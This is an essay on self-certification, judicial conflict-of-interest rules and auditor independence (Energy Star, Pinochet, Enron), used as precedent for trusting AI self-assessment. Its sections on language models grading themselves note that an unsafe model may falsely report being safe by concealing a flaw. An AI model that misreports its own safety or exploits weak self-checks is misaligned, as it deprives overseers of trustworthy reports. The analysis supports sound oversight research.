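# Self-certification and self-auditing in human institutions as precedent for trusting AI self-assessment

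## What self-assessment is and how human institutions bear on it

A self-assessment is a judgment that a person, firm or AI system makes about their own conduct or products. Taxpayers make one when they work out what they owe, as do manufacturers when they declare that their goods meet a standard. Courts, tax authorities and regulators have developed rules about when to accept such judgments and what checks to require. Those rules are now relevant to AI because developers ask models to report on their own behaviour and grade their own work, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the answers.

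### The Energy Star test

Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, is a well-documented case of self-certification. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 and later ran it jointly with the Department of Energy (DOE). For most products, the maker's own figures were enough to earn the label. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested what would happen if a maker lied. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four manufacturers, gave them websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones, and submitted 20 products that did not exist.

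Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 products, rejected 2 and had not answered on the other 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also eventually approved a petrol-driven alarm clock the size of a small generator, called "Black Gold". EPA officials thought that probably no one had read the description, since the efficiency figures looked plausible. In the radio report *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, Jonathan Meyer, one of the investigators, told Graham that the team began with fairly ordinary products and tried odd ones only after the ordinary ones were approved easily. When a dehumidifier was supposedly 20% more efficient than anything on Energy Star's list, staff e-mailed the fake company to ask whether the figure was right, and approved the product after the company said it was.

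Only 4 of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body, and both rejections came from that group. For a ventilating fan, officials contacted the laboratory that had supposedly tested it and learned that it had not. A light bulb failed for want of certification by a designated laboratory. But a room air cleaner, whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it, got through the same kind of requirement because staff accepted an e-mailed assurance and never contacted the outside laboratory. (The fourth, a string of lights, never got an answer.)

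GAO did not test what happened after products reached the shops. Officials said that spot checks and complaints from competitors kept manufacturers honest at that stage. But according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), the EPA tested no products in the programme's first decade and only 244 models between 2002 and 2009, when tens of thousands were listed.

The two agencies had already agreed in September 2009 to require tests in accredited laboratories, so the sting probably sped up the reform rather than caused it. Within three weeks of the sting's publication, EPA and DOE's *U.S. EPA, DOE Announce Changes to Bolster ENERGY STAR Program* (2010) ended automated approval and required full laboratory reports at once. From January 1, 2011, an outside certification body had to certify each new product before it could carry the label. The same bodies now retest a share of the models every year. They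 pick at least half of those at random, and the manufacturer may not choose the sample. Some manufacturers told GAO that they were thinking of taking part less because of the cost of these requirements.

### Who decides

Several arrangements are called self-assessment or closely resemble it. The most useful way to sort them is by who makes the decision based on the assessment.

| Arrangement | Who assesses | Who decides |
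|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person, firm or system concerned | Someone else, who may check or discount it |
| Self-certification | The person, firm or system concerned | The same party: its assessment settles the matter |
| Delegated certification | Employees of the regulated firm | Those same employees, using the regulator's approval power |
| Internal audit | A unit inside the organisation | The organisation's board and managers |
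| External audit | An outside firm | Investors, lenders or regulators who rely on its opinion |

Under delegated certification, Boeing employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines internal audit as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service", even though the organisation being examined pays the auditors' salaries. To address this conflict, the profession has internal auditors report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they review. External auditors face a milder form of the same conflict, which the Enron case made famous. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a presentation from the US standards institute NIST, describes a third party as having no interest in the sale between maker and buyer, but a financial interest in the assessment.

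Standards bodies would object to the term "self-certification". They call a maker's own statement a "supplier's declaration of conformity" and reserve "certification" for outsiders. Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, lists "self-certification" as a term to avoid in its entry for *first-party attestation*. Regulators use the term anyway, and it makes clear that the maker is deciding whether a product qualifies if the official approver adds nothing to the maker's word. Energy Star before 2011 could be described as a system of self-reports, since the EPA received each maker's data and kept the list of approved products, but its online tool approved every application that didn't trigger a programmed flag.

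### Interest and shared error

Self-assessments fail for two quite different reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for the other.

An assessor has an interest when its stake in the verdict gives it a reason to bias that verdict. Energy Star shows how large the stake can be. Federal agencies had to buy labelled or similarly designated products, and a rebate scheme of nearly $300 million encouraged shoppers to buy labelled appliances. One of GAO's invented companies received requests for large recurring orders of a power adapter simply because it appeared on the Energy Star website. A manufacturer with a borderline refrigerator can respond to such rewards by choosing test conditions that suit it, without inventing anything. GAO also noted earlier findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate their energy tests.

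Shared error can occur without any motive. The assessor misses a mistake because it made the work or resembles whatever made it. The standard example is the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA explains that the mirror's maker, Perkin-Elmer, tested its curve during the final shaping and polishing with an optical instrument called a reflective null corrector. Workers had assembled the instrument with one lens about 1.3 mm out of place, so they polished the mirror to match the fault. The final tests used the same instrument and gave data that looked "perfect", according to Rodney's *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*. No one discovered the error until the telescope was in orbit.

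Nobody at Perkin-Elmer stood to gain from a misshapen mirror, and an inspector with no connection to the company would also have passed it using the same null corrector. Independent optical consultants concluded that a cross-check against a second null corrector would have shown discrepancies too large to ignore. But a second measurement helps only if someone is obliged to act when it disagrees with the first. Other instruments did produce anomalies at the time, and the company's quality system never formally reported them.

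An assessor, then, is independent only if it has no stake in the thing it assesses and does not share that thing's errors. The everyday term "conflict of interest" covers only the first condition.

### How a language model can assess itself

A language model is a computer program that calculates what is likely to come next in a text. Its developer trains it by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions improve. Further training, which rewards some responses over others, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes software and carries out long tasks. The developer can then run as many copies as its computers allow, all with identical weights.

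Such a model can assess itself in four ways:

- It can answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it followed an instruction or skipped a step. This is a self-report if a person then decides what to do with the answer.
- It can rate its own output, for instance by scoring an essay it has just written or looking for bugs in its own code. If the code goes into use automatically whenever the score is high enough, that is self-certification.
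- It can grade the work of another copy. This looks like a second opinion, but the grader has the same weights as the author, so shared error is the obvious worry. A model that assesses itself, another copy of itself or a close relative from the same developer is a same-model auditor.
- It can help to build its own tests, by writing the questions, the scoring rules or the software that runs them. A flaw here could work like the misplaced lens, with the model and the yardstick wrong in the same direction.

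All four differ from a developer's assessment of its own product, the kind policy documents usually discuss. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency, found companies' internal evaluations of AI more mature than outside ones and said they had better access to the relevant material, but judged them "unlikely to be sufficient". A developer's self-assessment can also rely on the model's, as when a company declares its model safe partly because the model graded itself well.

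### Two rival arguments

People who look to human institutions for guidance on AI can draw opposite lessons. The argument from ordinary practice runs:

1. Institutions rely on self-assessment every day, in matters that count.
2. This reliance is reasonable when certain conditions hold.
3. The conditions are what make it reasonable. Nothing turns on the assessor's being a person or a firm.
4. People can arrange like conditions for AI systems.
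5. So people can trust AI self-assessment under those conditions.

The opening premise is well supported, at least for consumer goods. Merkel calls the supplier's declaration "by far the most common" way of vouching for products entering the world market. The conditions listed in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST guide (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), are low consequences if the product falls short, suitable penalties for selling bad products, and a means of getting them off the market. The guide joins these with "and/or", so a scheme need not meet them all.

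The argument from disaster runs:

1. Institutions let firms judge their own conduct, or pay whoever judged it, and learned through disasters such as Enron and the 737 MAX not to rely on the result.
2. Where self-assessment survived, particular conditions made it tolerable: the assessor had something to lose by lying, and other people held information that could expose a lie.
3. AI systems lack those conditions.
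4. Without them, nobody should let a self-assessment settle anything important.
5. So nobody should let AI self-assessment settle anything important.

Conditions matter in both arguments. The fourth premise of the argument from ordinary practice conflicts with the third premise of the argument from disaster over whether an AI system can meet those conditions. The arguments also draw on different samples of history. The argument from ordinary practice relies on millions of routine declarations that nobody writes about, while the argument from disaster relies on a few failures that inquiries have reported at length.

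### When a self-report is evidence

Both arguments speak of trusting or relying on a self-assessment, as if that were all or nothing. Probability theory gives a more exact way to put it. A report of "safe" is evidence of safety only to the extent that a safe model is likelier to give it than an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{answers "safe"} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{answers "safe"} \mid \text{safe})}$$

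Multiplying the prior odds that a model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after it has answered "safe". A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more reassuring the answer is.

Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe, and that safe models answer "safe" 99% of the time when asked. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe, and 891 of those answer "safe". How much that answer lowers the estimated risk depends on how many of the 100 unsafe models also give it. If 90 do, then 90 of the 981 "safe" answers are false, and a model that gives one still has a 9.2% chance of being unsafe, barely below the original 10%. If only 10 do, the risk falls to 10 in 901, or about 1.1%.

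| Unsafe models that answer "safe" | Likelihood ratio | Risk after "safe" | Risk after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.1% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 9.2% | 52.6% |
| 99% | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, most unsafe models answer "safe", so that answer provides almost no reassurance, but an admission still raises the risk from 10% to more than half. Asking can therefore be worthwhile for the few admissions it produces.

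Asking a model repeatedly lowers the risk only if its answers are at least partly independent. With the middle row's figures, ten "safe" answers in a row would cut the risk to about 4% if each answer were independent of the others. If a model that gives a false answer once gives it every time, ten answers provide no more evidence than one, and the risk stays at 9.2%. GAO's dehumidifier won its approval on a repeated answer of this sort. The calculation is the same whether an unsafe model answers "safe" because it is concealing something or because the flaw that makes it unsafe keeps it from recognising the problem.

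In the bottom row, 90% of the "safe" answers are correct, but they carry no information, because 90% of the models were safe to begin with. Self-assessments can have a good record of accuracy entirely because most of the population is good. When Energy Star relied on self-certification, the EPA Office of Inspector General bought 120 labelled products for *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) and found that 118 met the standard. The two failures were printers of the same model. However, 18 of 30 unlabelled products also met the standard. The label did carry some information (98% against 60%, in a small sample from three product categories), but much of its accuracy came from a standard that most products could meet anyway.

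The record since the reform also doesn't show whether outside certification did better. ENERGY STAR reports a compliance rate of 94% from retests of more than 1,200 products in 2023, which is lower than the inspector's 98%. But ENERGY STAR rules let the EPA nominate up to half of the models for retesting, and a sample that includes models suspected of failing will have a higher failure rate than an ordinary selection of products from stores.

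The inspector's figure doesn't measure how often a false claim would have succeeded. GAO measured something close to that. Of the 17 bogus products that received a decision, 15 got the label. Both findings can be true because a process that stops almost no liars will still produce accurate labels if few makers lie. GAO could get its number only by submitting fakes. The equivalent for AI is to put the question to models that the developer already knows are unsafe, but this helps only to the extent that those models answer as undetected unsafe models would.

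## The rule against judging one's own cause

One of the oldest limits on self-assessment is the legal rule *nemo iudex in causa sua*, which means that no one should judge their own case. The rule mainly guards against judges who have a stake in the outcome. It does little about errors that a judge shares with the party being judged.

### Origins

The Codex of the emperor Justinian, a sixth-century collection of Roman laws, has a section headed with the rule against judging one's own cause. Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), an essay on American public law, notes that an older Roman code seems to have derived the rule from a ban on testifying for oneself. Later law came to accept self-reports while still refusing self-certification. English courts have heard evidence from the parties to civil suits since 1851 and from criminal defendants since 1898, but no party may decide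 the case.

The leading English precedent is *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610). London's College of Physicians could fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and it kept part of the fines. It jailed Thomas Bonham, who sued. Chief Justice Edward Coke held that the college's officers could not be "judges, ministers, and parties" in the same matter. The college's share of the fines presumably went to its treasury rather than to the officers themselves, so even this early case concerned an institution's stake more than a personal one.

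John Locke made the rule part of his argument for having a government. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that people without a common authority have to judge their own disputes. Self-love then makes them favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. Locke's remedy was government, but not by an absolute monarch, who judges his own quarrels with his subjects. James Madison extended the idea in *Federalist No. 10* (1787), one of the essays urging Americans to adopt the Constitution. He wrote that a man's interest in his own cause "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Madison thought a legislative majority had the same problem when it voted on laws that favoured its own side.

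### Stakes that disqualify automatically

Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor and England's most senior judge, upheld an order in favour of a canal company in which he owned several thousand pounds' worth of shares. The company's opponent, Dimes, did not know about the shares. Cottenham himself had forgotten them, so they could hardly have influenced him, and nobody suggested that they had. In *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reversed his decision because he had a financial interest in the company, regardless of whether it had influenced him.

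For almost 150 years, only a financial or property interest automatically disqualified a judge. That changed with the case of Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, whom British police arrested in London in 1998 at Spain's request. On November 25 of that year, the House of Lords ruled 3–2 that he had no immunity from arrest. Amnesty International had joined the appeal to argue against immunity, and Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, was the unpaid chair of a charity that Amnesty controlled. According to the Law Gazette, a judge usually declares such a link and asks whether anyone objects. Pinochet's lawyers learned of Hoffmann's link only after the ruling.

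Five other Law Lords set the decision aside in December. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999) reasoned that a judge's stake in a civil suit is usually financial because civil suits are usually about money. This appeal was about a cause, so helping to run an organisation that promoted it was an equivalent stake. He kept the extension narrow, relying on the facts that Amnesty was a party, that it had joined to argue for a particular result, and that Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied body. The ruling is therefore unlikely to disqualify a judge who merely supports a charity.

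Pinochet's lawyers never alleged that Hoffmann was actually biased. Lord Goff said the result did not depend on whether Hoffmann had any opinion about extradition, and Lord Hope wrote that a judge cannot answer the objection by saying he is in fact impartial. Hoffmann had some evidence of his impartiality, since, according to The Independent, he had once ruled against Amnesty's position in another case. A senior lawyer told the paper that Hoffmann was probably confident of his objectivity and "couldn't see it from the point of view of an outsider". When seven judges reheard the appeal in 1999, they again denied Pinochet immunity, by 6–1, but for far fewer of the charges.

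### The imaginary observer

In most complaints about judges, the judge has no direct stake in the case. For these, English courts use the test from the House of Lords' *Magill v. Porter* (2001), better known as *Porter v Magill*. They ask whether a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would see "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased".

The person challenged in that case was an auditor, John Magill, who had investigated the sale of council homes in Westminster and found that the council's former leader, Shirley Porter, and others owed about £31 million for wilful misconduct. Partway through the investigation, he announced provisional findings at a televised press conference, beside a stack of ring binders that bore his firm's name and were watched by a security guard. When the accused asked him to step aside, Magill considered the request himself and wrote that he was not biased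 and would have no difficulty changing his mind.

A lower court had given weight to Magill's statement that he was fair. Lord Hope thought that "protestations of that kind are unlikely to be helpful", and agreed with an appeal judge who had given the statement none. A biased auditor and a fair one would both have written it, so it has a likelihood ratio near 1. His conduct did help him. He had told reporters at a press conference that his findings were provisional, and he later cleared three people whom he had provisionally found at fault. A biased auditor would have been less likely than a fair one to clear them. The Lords found no real possibility of bias, although they called the press conference an exercise in self-promotion.

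Porter also complained that Magill had acted as investigator, prosecutor and judge. Lord Hope saw some force in this, but a court had the power to rehear the whole case and substitute its own decision, and had done so. The Lords later accepted more limited court review in *Begum v Tower Hamlets* (2003), which Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence* summarises. A homeless woman turned down housing offered by a council, and one of the council's own managers reviewed the dispute. A court could correct the manager's legal errors but could not retry the facts. The Lords allowed this partly because an independent fact-finder for every such dispute would make welfare schemes slow and expensive.

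*Judiciary bias* (New Law Journal, 2008) describes the observer as neither complacent nor unduly suspicious. A judge may state what he knew at the time, and the court need not take the statement at face value, but nobody may cross-examine him on it. Groves calls the observer a "fiction" in *The Rule Against Bias* (2009), which seems right, because in practice judges decide how another judge's behaviour would look to someone who is not a judge.

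### American mayors and a coal company

American courts reached similar results through the constitutional guarantee of due process, which entitles people to a fair procedure before the state takes their liberty or property. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people whose mayor could try alcohol offences from anywhere in a county of more than half a million. The mayor received his court fees only when he convicted. The village kept half of each fine and paid the detectives and prosecuting lawyers a percentage from its share. In less than eight months of 1923, his "Liquor Court" collected over $20,000. When most of the village's voters signed a petition against the scheme, the mayor replied that he would continue it if the village needed the money.

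The mayor fined Tumey $100, the legal minimum, and the state argued that this showed he was not scheming to extract money from defendants. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the mayor, who was also the judge, had a "direct, personal, substantial" interest in convicting. He had made $696.35 from fees for convictions, not an enormous sum, as the Court later noted in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972).

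Two other cases about mayors show how remote a judge's stake has to be. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), Chief Justice Taft allowed a mayor to try cases although fines helped to fund his salary, because he earned the same whether he convicted or acquitted. In *Ward*, the mayor did not personally profit from convictions either, but fines supplied a substantial part of his town's revenue. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this stake was too great. It asked whether the situation offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge", so it made no difference whether the particular mayor was unusually honest.

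*Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) applied the same thinking to elections. A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million to the mine owner Hugh Caperton and his companies. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court. Benjamin refused several requests to step aside, then joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the award. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he should not have sat. Benjamin had examined his motives and concluded that he was impartial. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, did not question that conclusion but asked how such a debt of gratitude would affect an average judge. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts listed 40 questions that the ruling left for lower courts, beginning with how much money is too much.

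### Whose cause is it?

The word "own" does a lot of work in the maxim, and courts have had to decide how far it reaches.

**Relatives.** Under American federal law, a judge must withdraw if a party is the judge's spouse or is related to the judge or spouse within the third degree, which includes nieces and uncles but not cousins. English courts mostly judge such links by how they would look to the imaginary observer. Browne-Wilkinson thought that a judge who favours a friend is not strictly judging his own cause, because someone else benefits. Hoffmann's wife had worked for Amnesty for about 20 years, but the Lords did not have to decide whether her job would have mattered without his own position.

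**Former clients.** American rules depend more on the dispute than on the client. A judge must withdraw after acting as a lawyer in the same matter, or if a colleague did so while they practised together. If a former client has a new dispute, the only question is whether someone might reasonably doubt the judge's impartiality. In England, Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd* (1999) describes a further difficulty with part-time judges who are partners in law firms, because they have duties to clients they have never met. The Court of Appeal held that if the judge did not know about the connection, it could not have influenced him, so there is no appearance of bias. Ignorance therefore excuses a judge under the observer test, but not under the automatic rule applied to Cottenham.

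In *Helow* (2008), a Palestinian asylum seeker objected to a judge who belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers. The association's magazine had published articles hostile to the Palestine Liberation Organisation, with which the asylum seeker had connections. The Lords rejected the objection because the judge had never adopted the articles' views. So belonging to a body with opinions is different from running an arm of a party to the case.

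In *When not to sit*, Cooper (2007) warned tribunal members about lawyers who appear before people they have sat with as judges. A few years earlier, the House of Lords had told the Employment Appeal Tribunal to stop allowing this. Neither the lawyer nor the lay members had any money at stake, but the Lords were concerned that lay members might unconsciously give more weight to a lawyer whose legal guidance they were used to following.

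The rule can extend to a judge's earlier opinions. In *Davidson v Scottish Ministers* (2004), a judge had to interpret a law whose effect he had explained to Parliament as a government minister. The Lords held that an observer would see a real possibility that he would subconsciously avoid contradicting himself. This is about as close as the rule comes to dealing with shared error. But courts don't apply that reasoning consistently. In the United States, opinions that a judge forms during a case do not normally count as bias, even when the same judge then makes further rulings in that case.

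The judges in these cases were tied to the winner in different ways, through money, family, work or commitment. The closer the tie, the less proof courts need before they remove the judge. These tests were not designed to decide whether a copy of an AI model is the same party as the original or something more like a relative or colleague.

### When everyone has a stake

The US Constitution forbids Congress from cutting the pay of sitting federal judges. In *United States v. Will* (1980), a group of them argued that Congress had done so by cancelling pay rises in four years. Every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, had a financial stake in the outcome. The justices heard the case under the rule of necessity, which Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, sums up with a line from an earlier ruling: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". They ruled for the judges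 on two of the years and against them on the other two.

Vermeule doubts that this was necessary. American courts decline to hear cases for many practical reasons, and could have left the judges to lobby Congress like anyone else. He thinks the only plausible defence is that such suits protect judges from politicians who might punish them through their salaries, which benefits the public as well as the judges.

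Members of Congress also set their own pay. Madison told the Constitutional Convention that it would be indecent for legislators to put their hands into the public purse. The states could have paid them instead, but Alexander Hamilton objected that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid". The delegates decided to let Congress set its own pay. Some thought that voters would notice any abuse, and Roger Sherman worried that members would pay themselves too little. Since 1992, an amendment has delayed any change in pay until after the next election. Each chamber also judges its members' qualifications and can expel them. Madison feared that a majority would use expulsion against its opponents, so the convention required a two-thirds vote.

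### Vermeule's argument and the replies

From examples like these, Vermeule argues that the maxim is a "misleading half-truth". Sometimes no impartial decider exists. If federal courts do not settle the limits of their own power, state courts will settle the limits of theirs. Lawmakers who let an independent commission draw electoral districts still choose its members or can remove them later.

In other cases an impartial decider is available but has drawbacks. The simplest is expense. Small tennis tournaments save on umpires by letting players call the balls on their own side of the net until the last rounds. Each player can retaliate against bad calls, which keeps both fairly honest, but Vermeule expects this to break down towards the end of a match, when little time is left to retaliate. Impartial deciders may also lack expertise. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld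 a Wisconsin medical board that investigated doctors, brought charges and then judged them, which is close to what Coke had condemned in the College of Physicians. Using an outside decider can also weaken an institution's independence, as with congressional pay. Finally, people with a stake in a matter may act where a neutral official wouldn't bother.

Vermeule concludes that it is never enough to object that an arrangement makes someone judge in their own cause. The objector also has to show that an available alternative would be better after all the drawbacks of both are considered.

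Vermeule considers two replies. One is that the rule applies everywhere but other values can outweigh it. He accepts this, but says it reduces a supposedly inflexible rule to a reminder that impartiality is sometimes good. The other is that the rule is strict but narrow, covering only judges who are parties or have money at stake. He answers that this version may not even cover *Bonham*, where the conflict was institutional, and that it was not followed in *Will*, where the judges heard the case despite having a direct financial interest.

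A better reply to Vermeule is that his examples come mostly from the design of governments, where the rule was always a metaphor. In ordinary lawsuits it has far fewer exceptions. Lord Hope observed in the *Pinochet* case that judges had followed the automatic rule so consistently that no British civil court had needed to overturn a decision for breaching it in the twentieth century. Vermeule was writing about America, but the British record is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the principle might be "more exception than rule".

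Vermeule's examples also tend to include safeguards. Congress sets its own pay, but a change takes effect only after an election, and it needs a two-thirds vote to expel a member. Magill could judge a case he had investigated because a court could redo it from the start. Vermeule treats these safeguards as substitutes that make the rule unnecessary. One could equally say that designers who keep adding safeguards whenever they permit self-judging must regard it as suspect, which is how a presumption works. He denies that the rule is even a presumption, and this seems to be the weakest part of the essay. The objection doesn't affect his practical advice, which is to compare the available arrangements.

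The trade-off with independence is also less clear than it looks. Daly's *Administrative Law Values III* quotes a definition of independence as the framework that secures a tribunal's impartiality. On that view, the *Will* court accepted some partiality in one pay dispute to protect impartiality in thousands of other cases. This argument doesn't apply to cost or expertise, so Vermeule's point still stands for those.

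Both sides can find support in American history. The vice president normally presides over the Senate, but the chief justice presides when it tries a president, whose removal would promote the vice president. According to Amar (2026), in *Taney discussion of income tax from AUC notes*, several senators at Andrew Johnson's trial in 1868 said the rule was the reason for this arrangement. They argued that its spirit also applied to Benjamin Wade, the senator next in line for the presidency, but Wade voted anyway, in favor of conviction.

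### What each rationale assumes about the judge

Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule in *Leviathan* (1651), and modern judges have added a third. Not all of them would apply to a judge whom everyone knew to be unbiased.

Hobbes's first reason is accuracy: people act for their own benefit, so a judge with a stake in the case will tend to get the answer wrong. This assumes that the stake would sway the judge and that nobody can easily find out whether it has. The argument doesn't apply to a judge known to be unbiased, though such a judge could still miss his own mistakes. Removing him could even make the verdict less accurate if he understands the case better than his replacement. But it is hard to establish that a judge is unbiased. Magill's assurances were worthless as evidence, and he was cleared by a record of decisions that a biased person would probably not have made.

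Hobbes also argued from fairness to the other side. Even if a man were perfectly fit to judge his own cause, he wrote, letting him judge would mean that the other party must be allowed to judge too. The argument applies even to an unbiased judge, because the objection is to unequal power rather than a bad verdict. But it assumes that the judge is one party to a dispute and that another party could claim the same privilege, so it does not apply where there is no opponent, as when a person checks private accounts that affect nobody else.

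Of the reasons for the rule, the *Pinochet* judges stressed public confidence most. Lord Nolan wrote that the appearance of impartiality is "just as important as the reality". This assumes that outsiders can see a judge's connections but not whether he is biased. If the whole public could see that he was unbiased, his connections would not reduce their confidence. The argument still applies when only the judge and his colleagues know he is unbiased, which is why the first ruling was set aside despite Hoffmann's integrity. But public confidence alone gives no reason to object to a stake that nobody will ever discover.

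## Auditor independence before and after Enron

A company pays the auditors who check its accounts, so they openly have the kind of financial stake that would get a judge removed from a case. Accountants and legislators have tried various ways to keep auditors honest despite this, and most of the current American rules date from the collapse of Enron in 2001.

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines the statements in which managers report what their company earned, owns and owes. Auditors can't check every transaction, so they test samples. They count stock, compare recorded sales with contracts, question managers about their estimates and ask banks to confirm balances. They give an opinion on whether the statements fairly present the company's finances under the accounting rules. The statements are a self-report, and investors and lenders use the auditor's opinion to judge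 how far to believe it. US law requires public companies to obtain such an opinion every year.

Before 2002, government agencies and professional bodies shared responsibility for regulating American auditors (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The big firms also reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report around the time Enron failed.

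### Andersen's work for Enron

Enron was a Texas energy company that reported revenues of $101 billion for 2000. A briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2002) describes its rapid collapse. On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. On November 8, it said it was reducing the earnings it had reported since 1997. It declared bankruptcy on December 2.

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting in 2000, or roughly $1 million a week in total. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, which called the combination "an integrated audit". Most directors saw this as an advantage, since Andersen could help design complicated transactions from the start.

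The best-known of those transactions were the Raptors, four entities that were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments. A real hedge moves the risk to someone else. But the outside money in each Raptor was $30 million from a partnership run by Enron's finance chief, and the partnership was promised $40 million back within six months. The hedges were backed mostly by Enron's own stock, so they would fail if the stock fell along with the investments. Andersen advised on the Raptors throughout and billed about $1.3 million for it. In 2001, it concluded that the accounting method it had advocated for them broke the rules. Correcting the mistake reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

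Andersen had therefore been auditing its own advice. Its staff repeatedly raised concerns about the Raptors within the firm but never shared them with Enron's board. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

Enron's audit committee, the directors responsible for dealing with the auditor, formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year. It relied on what Andersen told it, and none of the members whom Senate staff interviewed had ever telephoned the firm. At the Senate hearing, Susan Collins asked the committee's former chairman, Robert Jaedicke, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, and added, "They would not last very long if they did that." If he was right, Andersen's annual assurance was no better evidence of its independence than John Magill's statement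 in the Westminster case that he was not biased.

In Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), Andersen admitted one error of judgement, about a different entity, but said in its defence that critical information about other partnerships had been withheld from it. That may well be true, and even an entirely independent auditor can be deceived. But it doesn't explain the Raptors, which Andersen helped design, or the misgivings it kept from the board. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had stopped auditing.

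### Five threats to independence

The international code of ethics for accountants lists five kinds of threat that can compromise an auditor. Most of them clearly involve either interest or shared error, though the code doesn't draw that distinction itself.

| Threat | How it arises | Interest or shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor stands to gain or lose money, for instance future fees | Interest |
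| Self-review | The auditor checks work or advice that came from its own firm | Mainly shared error |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position, for instance in a dispute | Interest |
| Familiarity | Long or close ties make the auditor too sympathetic or too trusting | Both |
| Intimidation | The client puts pressure on the auditor, for instance by threatening dismissal | Interest |

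Self-review is mainly a problem of shared error, but it also involves self-interest, since a firm that finds its own mistake has to admit it and may face a lawsuit. Familiarity is harder to classify because it can involve both. An auditor who likes a client's managers has a reason to go easy on them, and after ten years an auditor may also have absorbed their way of looking at the business and will then miss whatever they miss.

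Andersen faced at least three of these threats at once. It had $52 million a year to lose, it was reviewing its own advice, and it had seen Enron get a partner moved. Because these threats overlapped, Enron is a poor case for working out which one does the most damage. Self-review is the most directly relevant to AI, since a model that grades its own output is in much the same position as Andersen with the Raptors, even if it has no fee to protect.

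### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It regulates what auditors may sell to a client, how long they may work on its audit, where they may work next, who hires them and who inspects them.

**Consulting.** An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or do several other kinds of work for it. The ban mainly addresses self-review. It also reduces self-interest, because the auditor has less to lose if the client leaves. At Enron, though, Andersen would still have had an audit fee of about $25 million to lose. Auditors may sell a client tax advice if the audit committee approves it in advance. They may also discuss how the client should account for a planned deal, so the audit can still involve some self-review.

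**Partner rotation.** The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down from it after five years. The rule is meant to keep partners from becoming too familiar with the client, since a newcomer has no friendships to protect and may question accounting treatments that the last partner accepted. But the firm keeps the client, so the new partner inherits the firm's earlier conclusions and has the same reasons to keep the fee. The European Union goes further and generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

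A cooling-off rule bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. This reduces familiarity between former colleagues. It also makes auditors less valuable as recruits, so they have less reason to please a client in the hope of a job. But a year is short, and the rule would not have affected Enron's audit for 2000, because its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had moved there from Andersen in 1991.

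An audit committee of independent directors now hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. Managers have less power to intimidate an auditor because they can no longer dismiss one whose judgement they dislike. The ban on fees would have mattered at Enron, where Lord Wakeham, a director who had worried that Andersen was too close to management, was himself receiving $6,000 a month from the company as a consultant. But an audit committee still depends on managers for much of its information. Expertise does not ensure that it will ask hard questions either, since Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee, was a former professor of accounting.

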